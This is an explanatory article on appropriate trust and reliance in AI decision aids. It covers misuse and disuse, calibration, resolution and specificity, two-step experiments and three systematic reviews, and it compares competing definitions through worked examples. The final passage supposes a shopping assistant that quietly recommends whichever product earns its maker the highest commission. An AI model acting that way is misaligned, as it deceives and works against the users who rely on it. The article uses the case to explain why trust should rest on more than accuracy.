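# Fostering appropriate trust in AI: what confidence scores, explanations, trustworthiness cues and uncertainty communication achieve

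## What is appropriate trust, and why is more trust not the goal?

Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that matches how well an AI system actually performs. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s for people who supervised automated machinery. Researchers in human-computer interaction later applied it to software that gives advice, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan or a chatbot that answers legal questions. This software is often right but sometimes wrong, and its users can rarely check every output, so they have to decide case by case whether to accept its advice.

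*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition later reviews still use. If a driver has a train to catch and her navigation app shows a shortcut, her trust is her attitude that the app will get her to the station on time. The app's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that trust. Researchers usually measure trustworthiness as how often a system is right, so an app whose routes prove quickest on 80 trips out of 100 would score 80%. Reliance is behaviour, in this case taking the shortcut. If the driver had the whole afternoon free, she would hardly need to trust the app. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) notes that people need trust only where the outcome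 is uncertain and matters to them.

Trust and reliance can come apart. Lee and See separate them with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless something gets in the way. A driver may trust the app and have no time to type in the address. Another may distrust it and follow it anyway because she is in a strange city without a map. Bauhs and Cooke met this gap in an early experiment in 1994, which Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023). Information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Researchers therefore have a separate term for the behaviour they want. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect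 advice. (They disagree about how exactly to define the trust that should go with it.)

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See begin with accidents. Pilots left an autopilot in control while it crashed an Airbus airliner. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite problem in paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

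In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named these failures misuse and disuse, terms still in use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Studies of AI advice measure similar failures in individual decisions, where overreliance means following incorrect advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

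Raising trust cannot be the aim, because more trust can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an insurance assessor would judge 75 out of 100 claims correctly on her own, and an AI model that is right on 60 of them gives her a recommendation on each. If a friendlier interface persuades her to follow every recommendation, she will get 60 right instead of 75, although a questionnaire would show that her trust had gone up. If the model were right on 90 claims, following every recommendation would gain her 15 correct decisions. Nobody can tell whether an increase in trust is good or bad without knowing how accurate the system is. Wischnewski and colleagues make this point about studies that only compare users' trust with and without an explanation.

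Even the weaker model could help her. If she follows it only on the 60 claims it gets right, and is right herself on three quarters of the 40 it gets wrong, she makes 90 correct decisions. That is better than either would do alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But she would have to know which 60 recommendations to follow. With the strong model, she can reach 90 without knowing which recommendations are right, by accepting all of them. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the user is only complying and has no defence when the advice is wrong.

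People can misuse even very reliable systems. Lee and See report experiments in which people who monitored a highly reliable automatic system while doing other tasks were poor at noticing its failures. People whose only task was to monitor the system caught almost all of them. The findings were the same when researchers repeated the multitask experiment with highly experienced pilots, and again with rarer faults.

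Disuse often starts with false alarms. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers tend to set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, an alarm might catch 99% of faults but also go off on 5% of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 is a fault, 1,000 readings produce about 50 false alarms and one true one. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being fairly sensible, but will probably ignore the true alarm too.

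### From decision aids to appropriate reliance

The idea of matching trust to capability goes back to a 1987 paper by Muir on decision aids, computer systems that support a person's choices. Muir wanted users to be able to perceive how trustworthy an aid was. According to the survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), this could mean giving them data on the system's competence at a particular task and making its behaviour easier to observe. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes Muir's calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches the system's actual performance, with neither misuse nor disuse.

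Lee and Moray (1994) also considered operators' confidence in their own skill. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators chose how much of the work to leave to three automatic controllers and how much to do by hand, and rated their trust and self-confidence as they went. A fault continued to affect trust for several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence leaned towards automatic control.

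A person can judge a system accurately and still rely on it badly because they misjudge their own ability. Lee and See mention a study consistent with this, in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident that they knew the way.

Lee and See brought this work together seven years after Parasuraman and Riley. Their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They argue that this requires giving users information about a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They recommend that designers show past results, reveal intermediate steps in a form users can follow, and train users in what to expect. They also note that the most accurate system may be too complex to understand, which remains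 a problem. In some circumstances, a simpler and less capable system may serve people better because they can tell when to rely on it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See assess how appropriate a person's trust is by three properties.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If an app identifies 70% of plants correctly and a user expects it to be right about 70% of the time, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 95%, she overtrusts it, and if she expects 40%, she distrusts it. (Researchers also use "trust calibration" for the process that brings trust into line with trustworthiness.) Experience alone does not reliably produce this match. The early studies that Lee and See review found that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one. A poor start also has lasting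 effects. Lee and See suggest that people do not use a system they distrust, and so come to trust it even less.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the same user tries three plant apps that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. With good resolution, her trust would spread over about the same range. If she expects 68%, 70% and 72%, her trust barely reflects the large differences in capability. Her average expectation still matches the apps' average accuracy of 70%, so a researcher who looked only at averages would call her well calibrated.

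Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose an AI assistant summarises contracts correctly 95% of the time but gets only 65% of its citations of court cases right. A lawyer who trusts it at 80% for everything has low functional specificity, so she wastes time rechecking good summaries and misses bad citations. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in reliability over time. A navigation app might normally be right on 95% of trips, but only 50% during a marathon that closes half the streets. A driver whose trust drops on race day has high temporal specificity. It would be low if her trust reflected only the app's long-run record.

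For someone who receives advice one piece at a time, resolution and specificity probably matter more than overall calibration. A user who knows that a system is right 70% of the time still doesn't know which 30% of its answers to reject. Researchers still use the three properties, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) sets out in a review of research on AI coding tools.

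### The two-step procedure

Most researchers use the judge-advisor system to study whether people rely on AI appropriately. The participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. In the two-step procedure, participants answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer.

In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the AI highlighted to show whether they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used a variant with eight financial decisions. After the AI's message, participants saw the scenario again with their first choice already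 filled in, and could confirm or change it.

Trials are most informative about reliance when the AI disagrees with the participant's first answer. Suppose a participant predicts "no" and the AI predicts "yes". If the correct answer is "yes", switching is appropriate reliance and staying with "no" is underreliance. If the correct answer is "no", switching is overreliance and staying is appropriate. When the AI agrees with the first answer, the final answer shows little about reliance, since the participant would probably have given it anyway.

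In the one-step version, participants see the AI's suggestion straight away and answer once. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same* that earlier studies differ, among other ways, in whether they use a one-step or a sequential procedure. A one-step experiment is closer to much everyday use, where someone asks a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. But it doesn't show whether a participant who agrees with the AI followed its advice or reached the same answer independently. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and 4 showed the advice at the outset (some did both).

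The two-step procedure may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) collects earlier findings on this. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that participants who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, and Green and Chen found in 2019 that answering first improved the joint performance of person and AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested answering first as a remedy for overreliance. Levels of reliance from one-step and two-step experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

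Whichever version they choose, researchers need to know how good the advice is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test: researchers vary the system's trustworthiness and measure how much people rely on it. If one group receives advice that is right 60% of the time and another receives advice that is right 90% of the time, the second group should rely on it more. If reliance is equally high in both groups, something other than accuracy is causing it. Trust is called warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

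### Four ways to bring trust into line

Mehrotra and colleagues name four common approaches to fostering appropriate trust:

- A confidence score is a number the system gives for the probability that its output is correct, such as 85%, so that users can lean on high-scoring answers and check low-scoring ones.
- An explanation gives information about why the system produced an output, such as the input features that mattered most, so that users can notice faulty grounds.
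- A trustworthiness cue is anything in an interface from which users judge how far to trust the system, for instance a warning signal.
- Uncertainty communication tells users, through words, marks or a refusal to answer, where the system may be wrong.

In Lee and See's terms, explanations describe a system's process, while confidence scores and statements of uncertainty describe its performance. These three and trustworthiness cues all work by giving users information to judge by. Other researchers have tried to change how people use the information they already have, by training them or by making them stop and think before they can accept the system's advice.

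## What have the systematic reviews covered, and how did they choose their studies?

In a systematic review, researchers search databases with a fixed set of terms, keep the studies that meet stated criteria, and report how many they excluded. Three reviews deal directly with appropriate trust or appropriate reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues kept 65 papers, Wischnewski and colleagues kept 96, and Raees and Papangelis kept 22. The three teams used different criteria for what a study must contain, and this limits what each review can show.

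### Searches and filters

Mehrotra and colleagues published their review as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in November 2024. They began with a trial search for "appropriate trust" and "calibrated trust", and used 50 of the 186 results to find other terms for the same idea. Their final search had 12 terms, including "warranted trust", "optimal trust" and "over-trust". In June 2022 they ran it on Scopus, a general database of research articles, and on the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of the work on human-computer interaction. They looked for articles in English from 2012 onwards and found 1,697.

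To stay in the review, an article had to be peer-reviewed, involve people, define appropriate trust or a related concept, and treat that concept as measurable. This left 169 articles. Two of the reviewers read them all independently and discussed any disagreements with a senior colleague. They dropped literature reviews and articles that called for appropriate trust but did not define, measure or model it, which left 65 articles.

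The definition requirement suits the review's main aim, which is to compare definitions and sort them by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions. Of the articles whose full text the team looked for, 312 (75.3%) gave no definition. The filter was looser than this suggests, since an article could also qualify by citing someone else's definition or by describing a measure. But it is an odd way to choose evidence about interventions, because it could exclude a careful experiment that lacked a definition and keep a purely theoretical paper. The 65 papers include only 46 user studies. None of the 12 search terms contains the word "reliance", so the search could also have missed experiments described only in terms of overreliance.

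Wischnewski and colleagues call their work a scoping review, which maps a field rather than answering one narrow question. They searched Google Scholar and the proceedings of leading conferences in August 2022, added Scopus and the full ACM library in November, and followed up references. They set no start date, and the oldest study they included is from 1992. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. Three people tested the selection criteria on 12% of the papers and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.83). One person then judged the rest.

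To meet the reviewers' main criterion, researchers had to measure trust, by questionnaire, behaviour or bodily signals, and compare it with the system's known capability. Preferably, they also varied that capability. The reviewers excluded theoretical papers and interview studies, so all 96 papers report quantitative data on whether people's trust follows a system's capability.

This criterion left only two medical papers among the 96. When Wischnewski and colleagues went back through their search results, they found that various health papers had failed to meet it, many because they aimed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. Researchers had studied trust in medical systems, but much of their work couldn't distinguish appropriate trust from inappropriate trust.

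The survey also covers far more than AI. Participants in its studies screened baggage, ran a simulated juice plant and sat in automated cars. Only five studies used systems that the reviewers could identify as machine learning, and eight referred specifically to AI, although many papers didn't say what technology the system used.

Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM library in December 2025 for "appropriate reliance", "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" together with terms for AI. They limited the search to 2018 onwards and found 729 results. They kept full, peer-reviewed papers in which people made decisions with advice from an AI and the researchers used an objective measure of appropriate reliance. This measure had to account for both what the person decided and whether the AI was right. For example, the share of incorrect advice that people follow would qualify.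 They excluded studies that reported only how accurate people were, how often they agreed with the AI or how often they switched to its answer.

Agreement was excluded because the same agreement rate can result from good or poor judgments about when to accept the AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right on 80 cases out of 100, and a participant agrees with it on 80. She may have accepted all 80 correct answers and rejected all 20 wrong ones, which would be perfect, or she may have accepted only 60 of the correct answers and all 20 wrong ones.

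Raees and Papangelis included only 22 papers, and checking those papers' references added none. All 22 measure the behaviour that matters for appropriate reliance, but they are a small base for conclusions about any one intervention. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that they may have missed studies that measured reliance under the name "appropriate trust".

### What would happen to the same experiment in each review?

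Suppose researchers show 200 people a model's recommendations on loan applications, and half of them also see explanations. Everyone then fills in a trust questionnaire. The average rating is 5.4 out of 7 in the group that saw explanations and 4.8 in the other group.

Wischnewski and colleagues exclude this design because it doesn't show whether the model deserved the extra trust. Raees and Papangelis would also exclude it, because the researchers recorded no decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues could include it if the paper defined appropriate trust and presented the questionnaire as a measure of it. Readers of their review could then mistake the study for evidence about appropriate trust.

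The researchers could make the experiment more informative by varying the model's accuracy, or by recording people's answers before and after the advice. The table shows how each change would affect its chances.

| What the researchers do | Mehrotra and colleagues | Wischnewski and colleagues | Raees and Papangelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare trust ratings with and without an explanation | Possibly, if they define appropriate trust | No | No |
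| Also give some people a model that is 60% accurate and others one that is 90% accurate, and check whether trust differs | Possibly, if they define appropriate trust | Yes | No |
| Also count how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice | Possibly, if they define appropriate trust | Yes | Yes |

### Overlaps, dates and neighbouring reviews

The three corpora total 183 papers, but some papers appear in more than one. The reviews by Mehrotra and colleagues and by Wischnewski and colleagues were based on searches made within months of each other, and they share many experiments, such as a 2020 study of confidence scores by Zhang and colleagues. Their reports that confidence scores can help therefore rest partly on the same result. The corpus of Raees and Papangelis overlaps much less with the others because 20 of its 22 papers date from 2023 to 2025, after the other two teams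 had finished searching. The remaining two, from 2020 and 2021, are also among the 65 papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review.

Both reviews finished their searches before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so neither could include studies of how people use it. Wischnewski and colleagues ran their last search eight days before the release, and Mehrotra and colleagues ran theirs more than five months before it. Mehrotra and colleagues list the end date among their limitations and recommend that future work include large language models.

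Even the newest review has little on chatbots. The models that Raees and Papangelis list are mostly conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and seven of the 22 studies used simulated AI. They call reliance on generative AI "highly underexplored". The usual measures of reliance require a single correct answer, and the tasks people give generative AI often don't have one. Readers who want evidence on chatbots have to go to the individual studies.

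Several other reviews cover neighbouring ground:

- Bach and colleagues, in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2022), took 23 empirical studies and asked how they defined user trust, what influenced it and how they measured it, so their subject is trust in general rather than whether it is appropriate.
- Ueno and colleagues, in *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2022), mapped the models and measures of trust that researchers had used for robots, vehicles, decision aids and other systems, and found that most of the work did not use an established model of trust.
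- Eckhardt and colleagues, in *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024), covered research on reliance up to 2023, but Raees and Papangelis note that little of it dealt specifically with appropriate reliance.

### Two ways to classify interventions

Mehrotra and colleagues sort their papers into four families of methods. The largest, with about 52% of the papers, is methods meant to make systems more transparent by telling users what the AI can and cannot do. It includes 16 papers on explanations, 12 on confidence scores and 3 on uncertainty communication. It also includes a driving-simulator study that used the smell of lemon to signal that the automation had become less reliable, and lavender to signal that it had become more reliable.

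A second family, with 21% of the papers, concerns users' thinking and perception, including training, nudges, forced waits and human-like design. Another 12 papers offer theoretical models or guidelines. The last family, with 14% of the papers, covers what the reviewers call the continuum of trust, which includes distrust and trust that is too high or too low. Some of these papers try to identify when a user's trust most needs correcting, such as when an automated car detects a pedestrian.

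This scheme shows where researchers have put their effort, but it doesn't separate interventions cleanly. The models and guidelines mostly propose ways to design systems without testing them. The review doesn't count trustworthiness cues separately, even though it names them among the main approaches. They appear in several places, including a theoretical model of how AI systems communicate their trustworthiness.

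Wischnewski and colleagues instead describe interventions along four dimensions, so that each intervention has a position on all of them:

- *Timing.* Some interventions come before or after people use the system, and others come during use. Khastgir and colleagues told people in advance what an automated vehicle could and could not do, whereas a confidence score appears while someone is making a decision.
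- *Warranted or unwarranted.* Accurate information about a system's limits gives people a good reason to adjust their trust. A human-like appearance can raise trust without making the system any better, as de Visser and colleagues found with computer agents.
- *Static or adaptive.* A static intervention is the same however the user behaves. Okamura and Yamada built an adaptive one for a task that involved spotting potholes, with prompts that appeared only when a participant was relying on the system too much or too little.
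- *Performance or process.* This dimension comes from Lee and See. A reliability figure is about performance, and an explanation is about process.

Suppose a loan officer sees "85% confident" next to every recommendation. This score is static, appears during use and describes the model's performance. It is warranted if the model is right on about 85% of such cases. A list of the three features that mattered most would also be static and appear during use, but it would describe the model's process. Mehrotra and colleagues would put both displays in the transparency family. Wischnewski and colleagues separate them because a user has to do extra work with an explanation. If the officer knows that the model gave most weight to the applicant's income, she still has to work out how likely it is to be right, and people differ in how well they can do this.

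The dimensions also help classify methods whose names could mislead. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested "adaptive explanations", which change with the AI's confidence. These would count as static here because they don't respond to whether the user is relying on the AI too much or too little.

### What can a count of papers show?

All three reviews are narrative, meaning the reviewers describe results in words and sometimes count how many papers support each conclusion. Mehrotra and colleagues write that "most papers supported" the idea that transparency helps people trust appropriately, but they don't say how many. In their summary table, around 37% of papers report an effect of transparency and 52% try to improve it, so "most" probably refers to a smaller group than all the papers that try to improve transparency.

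Deciding whether a paper counts for or against a method is also harder than it sounds. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve appropriate trust. Two sentences later, they cite the same paper for the finding that explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. Both citations may be fair, because one paper can test several designs and report several outcomes, but a tally has to assign the paper to a category.

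The tally in Raees and Papangelis has similar problems. They count seven studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative influence and six with no explicit effect. But their list of interventions includes only five of the positive studies, and two of those five appear again under another heading. The list omits nine of the 22 studies. Some of the entries with a negative influence, such as task difficulty, are conditions under which people relied on AI badly, not interventions.

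A count of papers still shows which methods researchers have tried and which they have neglected, and a single sound experiment is enough to show that an effect is possible. But a count cannot show how large an effect is, and it can even suggest the wrong direction.

Suppose a warning label raises the share of people who reject a piece of wrong advice from 50% to 60%. Ten teams test it, each with 100 people who see the label and 100 who don't. A study of this size has about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so on average three teams will report that the label works and seven will report no effect. A reviewer who counts papers would conclude that the label probably doesn't work.

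In a meta-analysis, researchers combine the size of the effect in each study and give more weight to the more precise studies. With these ten experiments, they would have 1,000 people in each group and would typically estimate an improvement of about 10 percentage points, give or take 4, which clearly shows that the label works. Reducing each study to a yes or a no, as the count did, discards most of that evidence.

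Meta-analysis has its own weaknesses. If journals published only the three successful studies, a count would show three successes and no failures, and a meta-analysis would overestimate the benefit. Researchers can look for signs of this bias, but they can't recover unreported results.

They also need outcomes similar enough to combine, which is a serious obstacle here. Studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey measured trust with long questionnaires, single questions, compliance with advice and eye-tracking. An average of a trust rating and the share of wrong advice people followed would have no clear meaning. The 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis are more alike, but only 13 of them use overreliance, the most common measure of appropriate reliance, and those 13 test many different interventions.

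Even when the measures match, an average can hide differences that matter to a designer. If an explanation improves decisions by 10 points among experts and worsens them by 10 points among novices, the average effect in a meta-analysis with equal numbers of both would be zero. Meta-analysts therefore also estimate how much results vary between studies, and look for features of the users, tasks or systems that could account for the variation.

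## Why do researchers disagree about what appropriate trust means?

Reviewers can combine studies only if the studies concern the same thing, and researchers do not agree on what appropriate trust is. Mehrotra and colleagues found no definition in 75.3% of articles, and 16 of the 65 papers they kept introduced new definitions, often without relating them to earlier ones. Definitions vary partly because researchers come from different fields. Those who study robots usually tie trust to performance, while psychologists are more interested in how people relate to each other. But the same person's trust in the same situation can also be appropriate under one definition and inappropriate under another.

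### Expectations, reasons and results

The most common approach compares what a user expects with what a system does. Yang and colleagues (2020) define appropriate trust as the alignment between a system's perceived and actual performance, and 38% of the papers in Mehrotra and colleagues' review use roughly this definition. Lee and See call this calibration, and it doesn't depend on how the user formed the expectation.

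Danks (2019) also requires people to have reasons for their trust. He defines trust as appropriate when a person has justified beliefs that the trustee has suitable dispositions, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that suit her. If someone only guessed, correctly, that a weather app is right on 85% of days, her trust would not be appropriate. It probably would be if she had compared a year of the app's forecasts with the weather, even if an unusual year had made her estimate slightly wrong.

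Wang and Yin (2021) define appropriate trust without reference to people's beliefs, as the share of tasks on which people either used a model's correct prediction or did not use an incorrect one. This is a definition of appropriate reliance rather than trust. They also treat this share as the accuracy of people's final decisions, but the two are the same only when there are two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one.

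Two people can both handle an AI's advice almost perfectly and still differ widely in the accuracy of their final decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example in which Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right on only 10% of the images. The AI's explanations let both of them tell when it is right, so they accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 82% of the images right, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55%.

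"Justified trust" has at least three meanings. For Akula and colleagues (2020), it depends on whether users understand a model well enough to predict its output. A user who can predict that a model will mistake every bus for a lorry would do well on this test, although she has good reason to ignore its labels for buses. Mehrotra and colleagues use the term for behaviour that suits a system's trustworthiness. Sociologists call trust in another person justified if that person did not betray it.

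Researchers who define appropriate reliance disagree as well. Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies into three views:

- *Traditional* (10 studies). People should follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, whatever they thought beforehand.
- *Appropriateness* (10 studies). Schemmer and colleagues (2023) count only the cases in which a person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also infers nothing about reliance from cases in which the two already agree.
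- *Dominance* (2 studies). Cabitza and colleagues ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

If someone starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and switches to it, that is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

### Beliefs, intentions and actions

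Mehrotra and colleagues try to organize these terms with a mapping based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Much like Lee and See, they separate what a person believes about a system from what she intends to do and what she does.

Mehrotra and colleagues place appropriate, calibrated, warranted and contractual trust among beliefs, well-placed and responsible trust among intentions, and justified trust among actions. On well-placed trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill wrote in 2002 that only people who understand a proposal and are free to refuse it can place their trust well. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping doesn't fit every author's usage. Wang and Yin's "appropriate trust", for example, would belong among actions.

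For appropriate trust itself, they give a formula:

**T(human, agent)(Belief) = TW(agent)**

Here, trust means a person's belief about how trustworthy an agent is, and it is appropriate when that belief matches how trustworthy the agent actually is. The person overtrusts the agent if she believes it is more trustworthy than it is, and undertrusts it if she believes it is less so. Calibrated trust requires the same match, but also a process of correction over time, so someone's trust can be appropriate from the start without any calibration.

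Unlike many of the definitions, the formula separates trust from behaviour. But it is hard to apply because its two sides are usually measured in different units. A researcher might find that users rate their trust in a system at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the system is right 80% of the time. The rating is 80% of the maximum score, but only 77% of the way up the scale from its lowest point. Neither figure means that users expect the system to be right 80% of the time, so nobody can say whether the two sides are equal.

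Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati solve this problem in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) by expressing both a person's trust and the system's actual behavior as probabilities. Her trust is appropriate if her estimate of how likely the system is to do what she expects matches the real likelihood. If she thinks a delivery robot has a 90% chance of reaching the right door, and it does so 90% of the time, her trust is appropriate. Researchers can also use her estimate to work out whether she should accept a particular decision, given what she stands to gain or lose. But they still have to find out what her estimate is, and many questionnaires don't include a question about it.

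Trust can match trustworthiness by luck, even when both are measured in the same unit. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose polished design leads a visitor to trust it although she knows little about its products. If she expects 95% of orders to arrive as described, and 95% happen to do so, her trust satisfies the formula. But she would have trusted a fraudulent shop with the same design just as much. Her trust is appropriate in the first shop and would be badly misplaced in the second, although she judges both by the same poor method.

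### What caused the trust?

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, deal with luck by asking what caused the trust. They define a contract as any behaviour a user expects from a model, such as accurate predictions, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. Contractual trust is the belief that the model will keep a particular contract. The model is trustworthy for that contract if it is capable of keeping it.

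This allows someone to trust and distrust the same program. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is confident that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. The same idea also changes what it means to trust a model's accuracy. A model that is right only half the time can still be useful if an explanation shows which types of case it handles well and which badly, because users can then anticipate when it will be right.

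Contractual trust can be mistaken. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Companies with large budgets tend to build better models and better interfaces, so people who trust products with good interfaces will often be right. But if the interface causes their trust, that trust is unwarranted, and making the model worse will not reduce it.

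To test for this, they suggest changing how trustworthy the model really is and measuring people's trust before and after. The larger the change in trust, the more of the original trust was warranted. In the online shop example, a researcher would keep the design and make the deliveries worse. If new visitors trusted the shop as much as earlier visitors had, its reliability could not be the cause of their trust.

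The test identifies trust that matches a model's trustworthiness only by luck, but trust can pass the test and still be far too high. A user might expect a model to be right 99% of the time when its real accuracy is 90%. If the accuracy then falls to 60% and she lowers her expectation to 95%, her trust is partly warranted because it responded to the model's trustworthiness, but she now overtrusts the model by 35 percentage points instead of 9.

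People also need a chance to notice the change. A model whose accuracy has fallen to 60% still has about a 22% chance of getting the next three cases right. If researchers measured trust again after three cases, some participants would have seen no errors and would have no reason to trust the model less.

### Right about the system, wrong on a fifth of the cases

An archivist uses a model to date old letters by decade. She knows from a large test that it is right 80% of the time. Working alone, she is right 65% of the time. She can't tell which of the model's dates are wrong, so she accepts them all. Out of 100 letters, she files 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

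Her belief about the model is accurate, so her trust is appropriate by Mehrotra and colleagues' formula. But she has followed incorrect advice on 20 letters, and a researcher who judged her behaviour would count each as overreliance.

She could follow fewer of the model's wrong dates and still do worse overall. If she picked 20 letters at random and dated them herself, she would follow about 16 wrong dates instead of 20. But she would date only 13 of those 20 letters correctly, while the model would have got 16 right, so her total of correct dates would fall from 80 to 77.

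Fok and Weld make two objections to the standard that counts 20 failures, which they call outcome-graded reliance. Nobody can apply it until the result is known, so a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had an unlucky outcome would have relied on her inappropriately. Identical decisions can also be graded differently under this standard. If two loan applications have the same details and the AI gives the same advice on both, one borrower may repay and the other default. A loan officer who followed the advice on both would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not tell the applications apart.

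They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person should accept advice when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and reject it otherwise. By this standard, the archivist acted appropriately on all 100 letters, because on each one the model had an 80% chance of being right and she had a 65% chance.

That verdict depends on what the archivist knows, so it can change even if the model doesn't. The model might date 72 of 80 typed letters correctly but only 8 of 20 handwritten ones, which is still 80% overall. Accepting every date is sensible until she learns this. She should then date the handwritten letters herself, which would give her about 13 correct instead of 8 and raise her total to 85.

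Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually leave their camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it can fail. People may also use the advice itself to decide when to rely on it. For example, if they know that a model rarely raises a false alarm, they may check only its negative results. Someone who knows only how accurate she and the AI have been on average will always defer to the same one, so she can't do better than the more accurate of the two.

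Under the strategy-graded standard, it is unclear how to judge the archivist if she could have discovered the problem with handwriting in five minutes but never looked. Researchers could judge her by what she knew or by what she could easily have found out. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information she could base her expectation on, but they don't settle which she must use. Researchers also find it much easier to count wrong decisions than to establish what each participant knew.

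The table shows how the main definitions apply to the archivist before she learns about the handwriting.

| Definition | Is her trust or reliance appropriate? |
|---|---|
| Perceived performance matches actual performance (Yang and colleagues) | Yes, she expects 80% and gets 80% |
| Justified belief in suitable dispositions (Danks) | Yes, because her belief rests on a large test |
| Warranted trust (Jacovi and colleagues) | Yes, if a worse test result would have lowered her trust |
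| Ability to predict the model's output (Akula and colleagues) | Unknown, since she might have no idea which decade it will choose |
| Correct advice followed, incorrect advice rejected (Wang and Yin) | On 80 letters out of 100 |
| Strategy-graded reliance (Fok and Weld) | On all 100 letters |

Outcomes still matter. A designer needs to know that 20 errors get through, because a better interface might help the archivist catch some of them. But the count measures how well the archivist and the model do together with the information available, so it doesn't show that she made 20 errors of judgment.

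A rising score can mislead in the same way. In an experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants handled the AI's advice appropriately on 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall advice, and on 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each type of data. However, the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so following it more often raised the score. Someone who accepted all of its advice would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any group.

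### Is trustworthiness only ability?

Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the definitions they collected treat trustworthiness as ability, meaning how well a system does its task, which they think is too narrow. They draw on a 1995 model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which adds integrity (keeping to principles that the trustor accepts) and benevolence (being disposed to do the trustor good). Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, treats beliefs about trustworthiness as beliefs about ability, integrity and benevolence. Mehrotra has also tested explanations that express a system's integrity.

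Trust that matches an AI's ability may still be inappropriate. A shopping assistant might describe products correctly 98% of the time and still recommend whichever one earns its maker the highest commission. A user who expects 98% of its descriptions to be correct is well calibrated. But if she also assumes its recommendations are in her interest, she is making a serious mistake that no measure of its accuracy would reveal.

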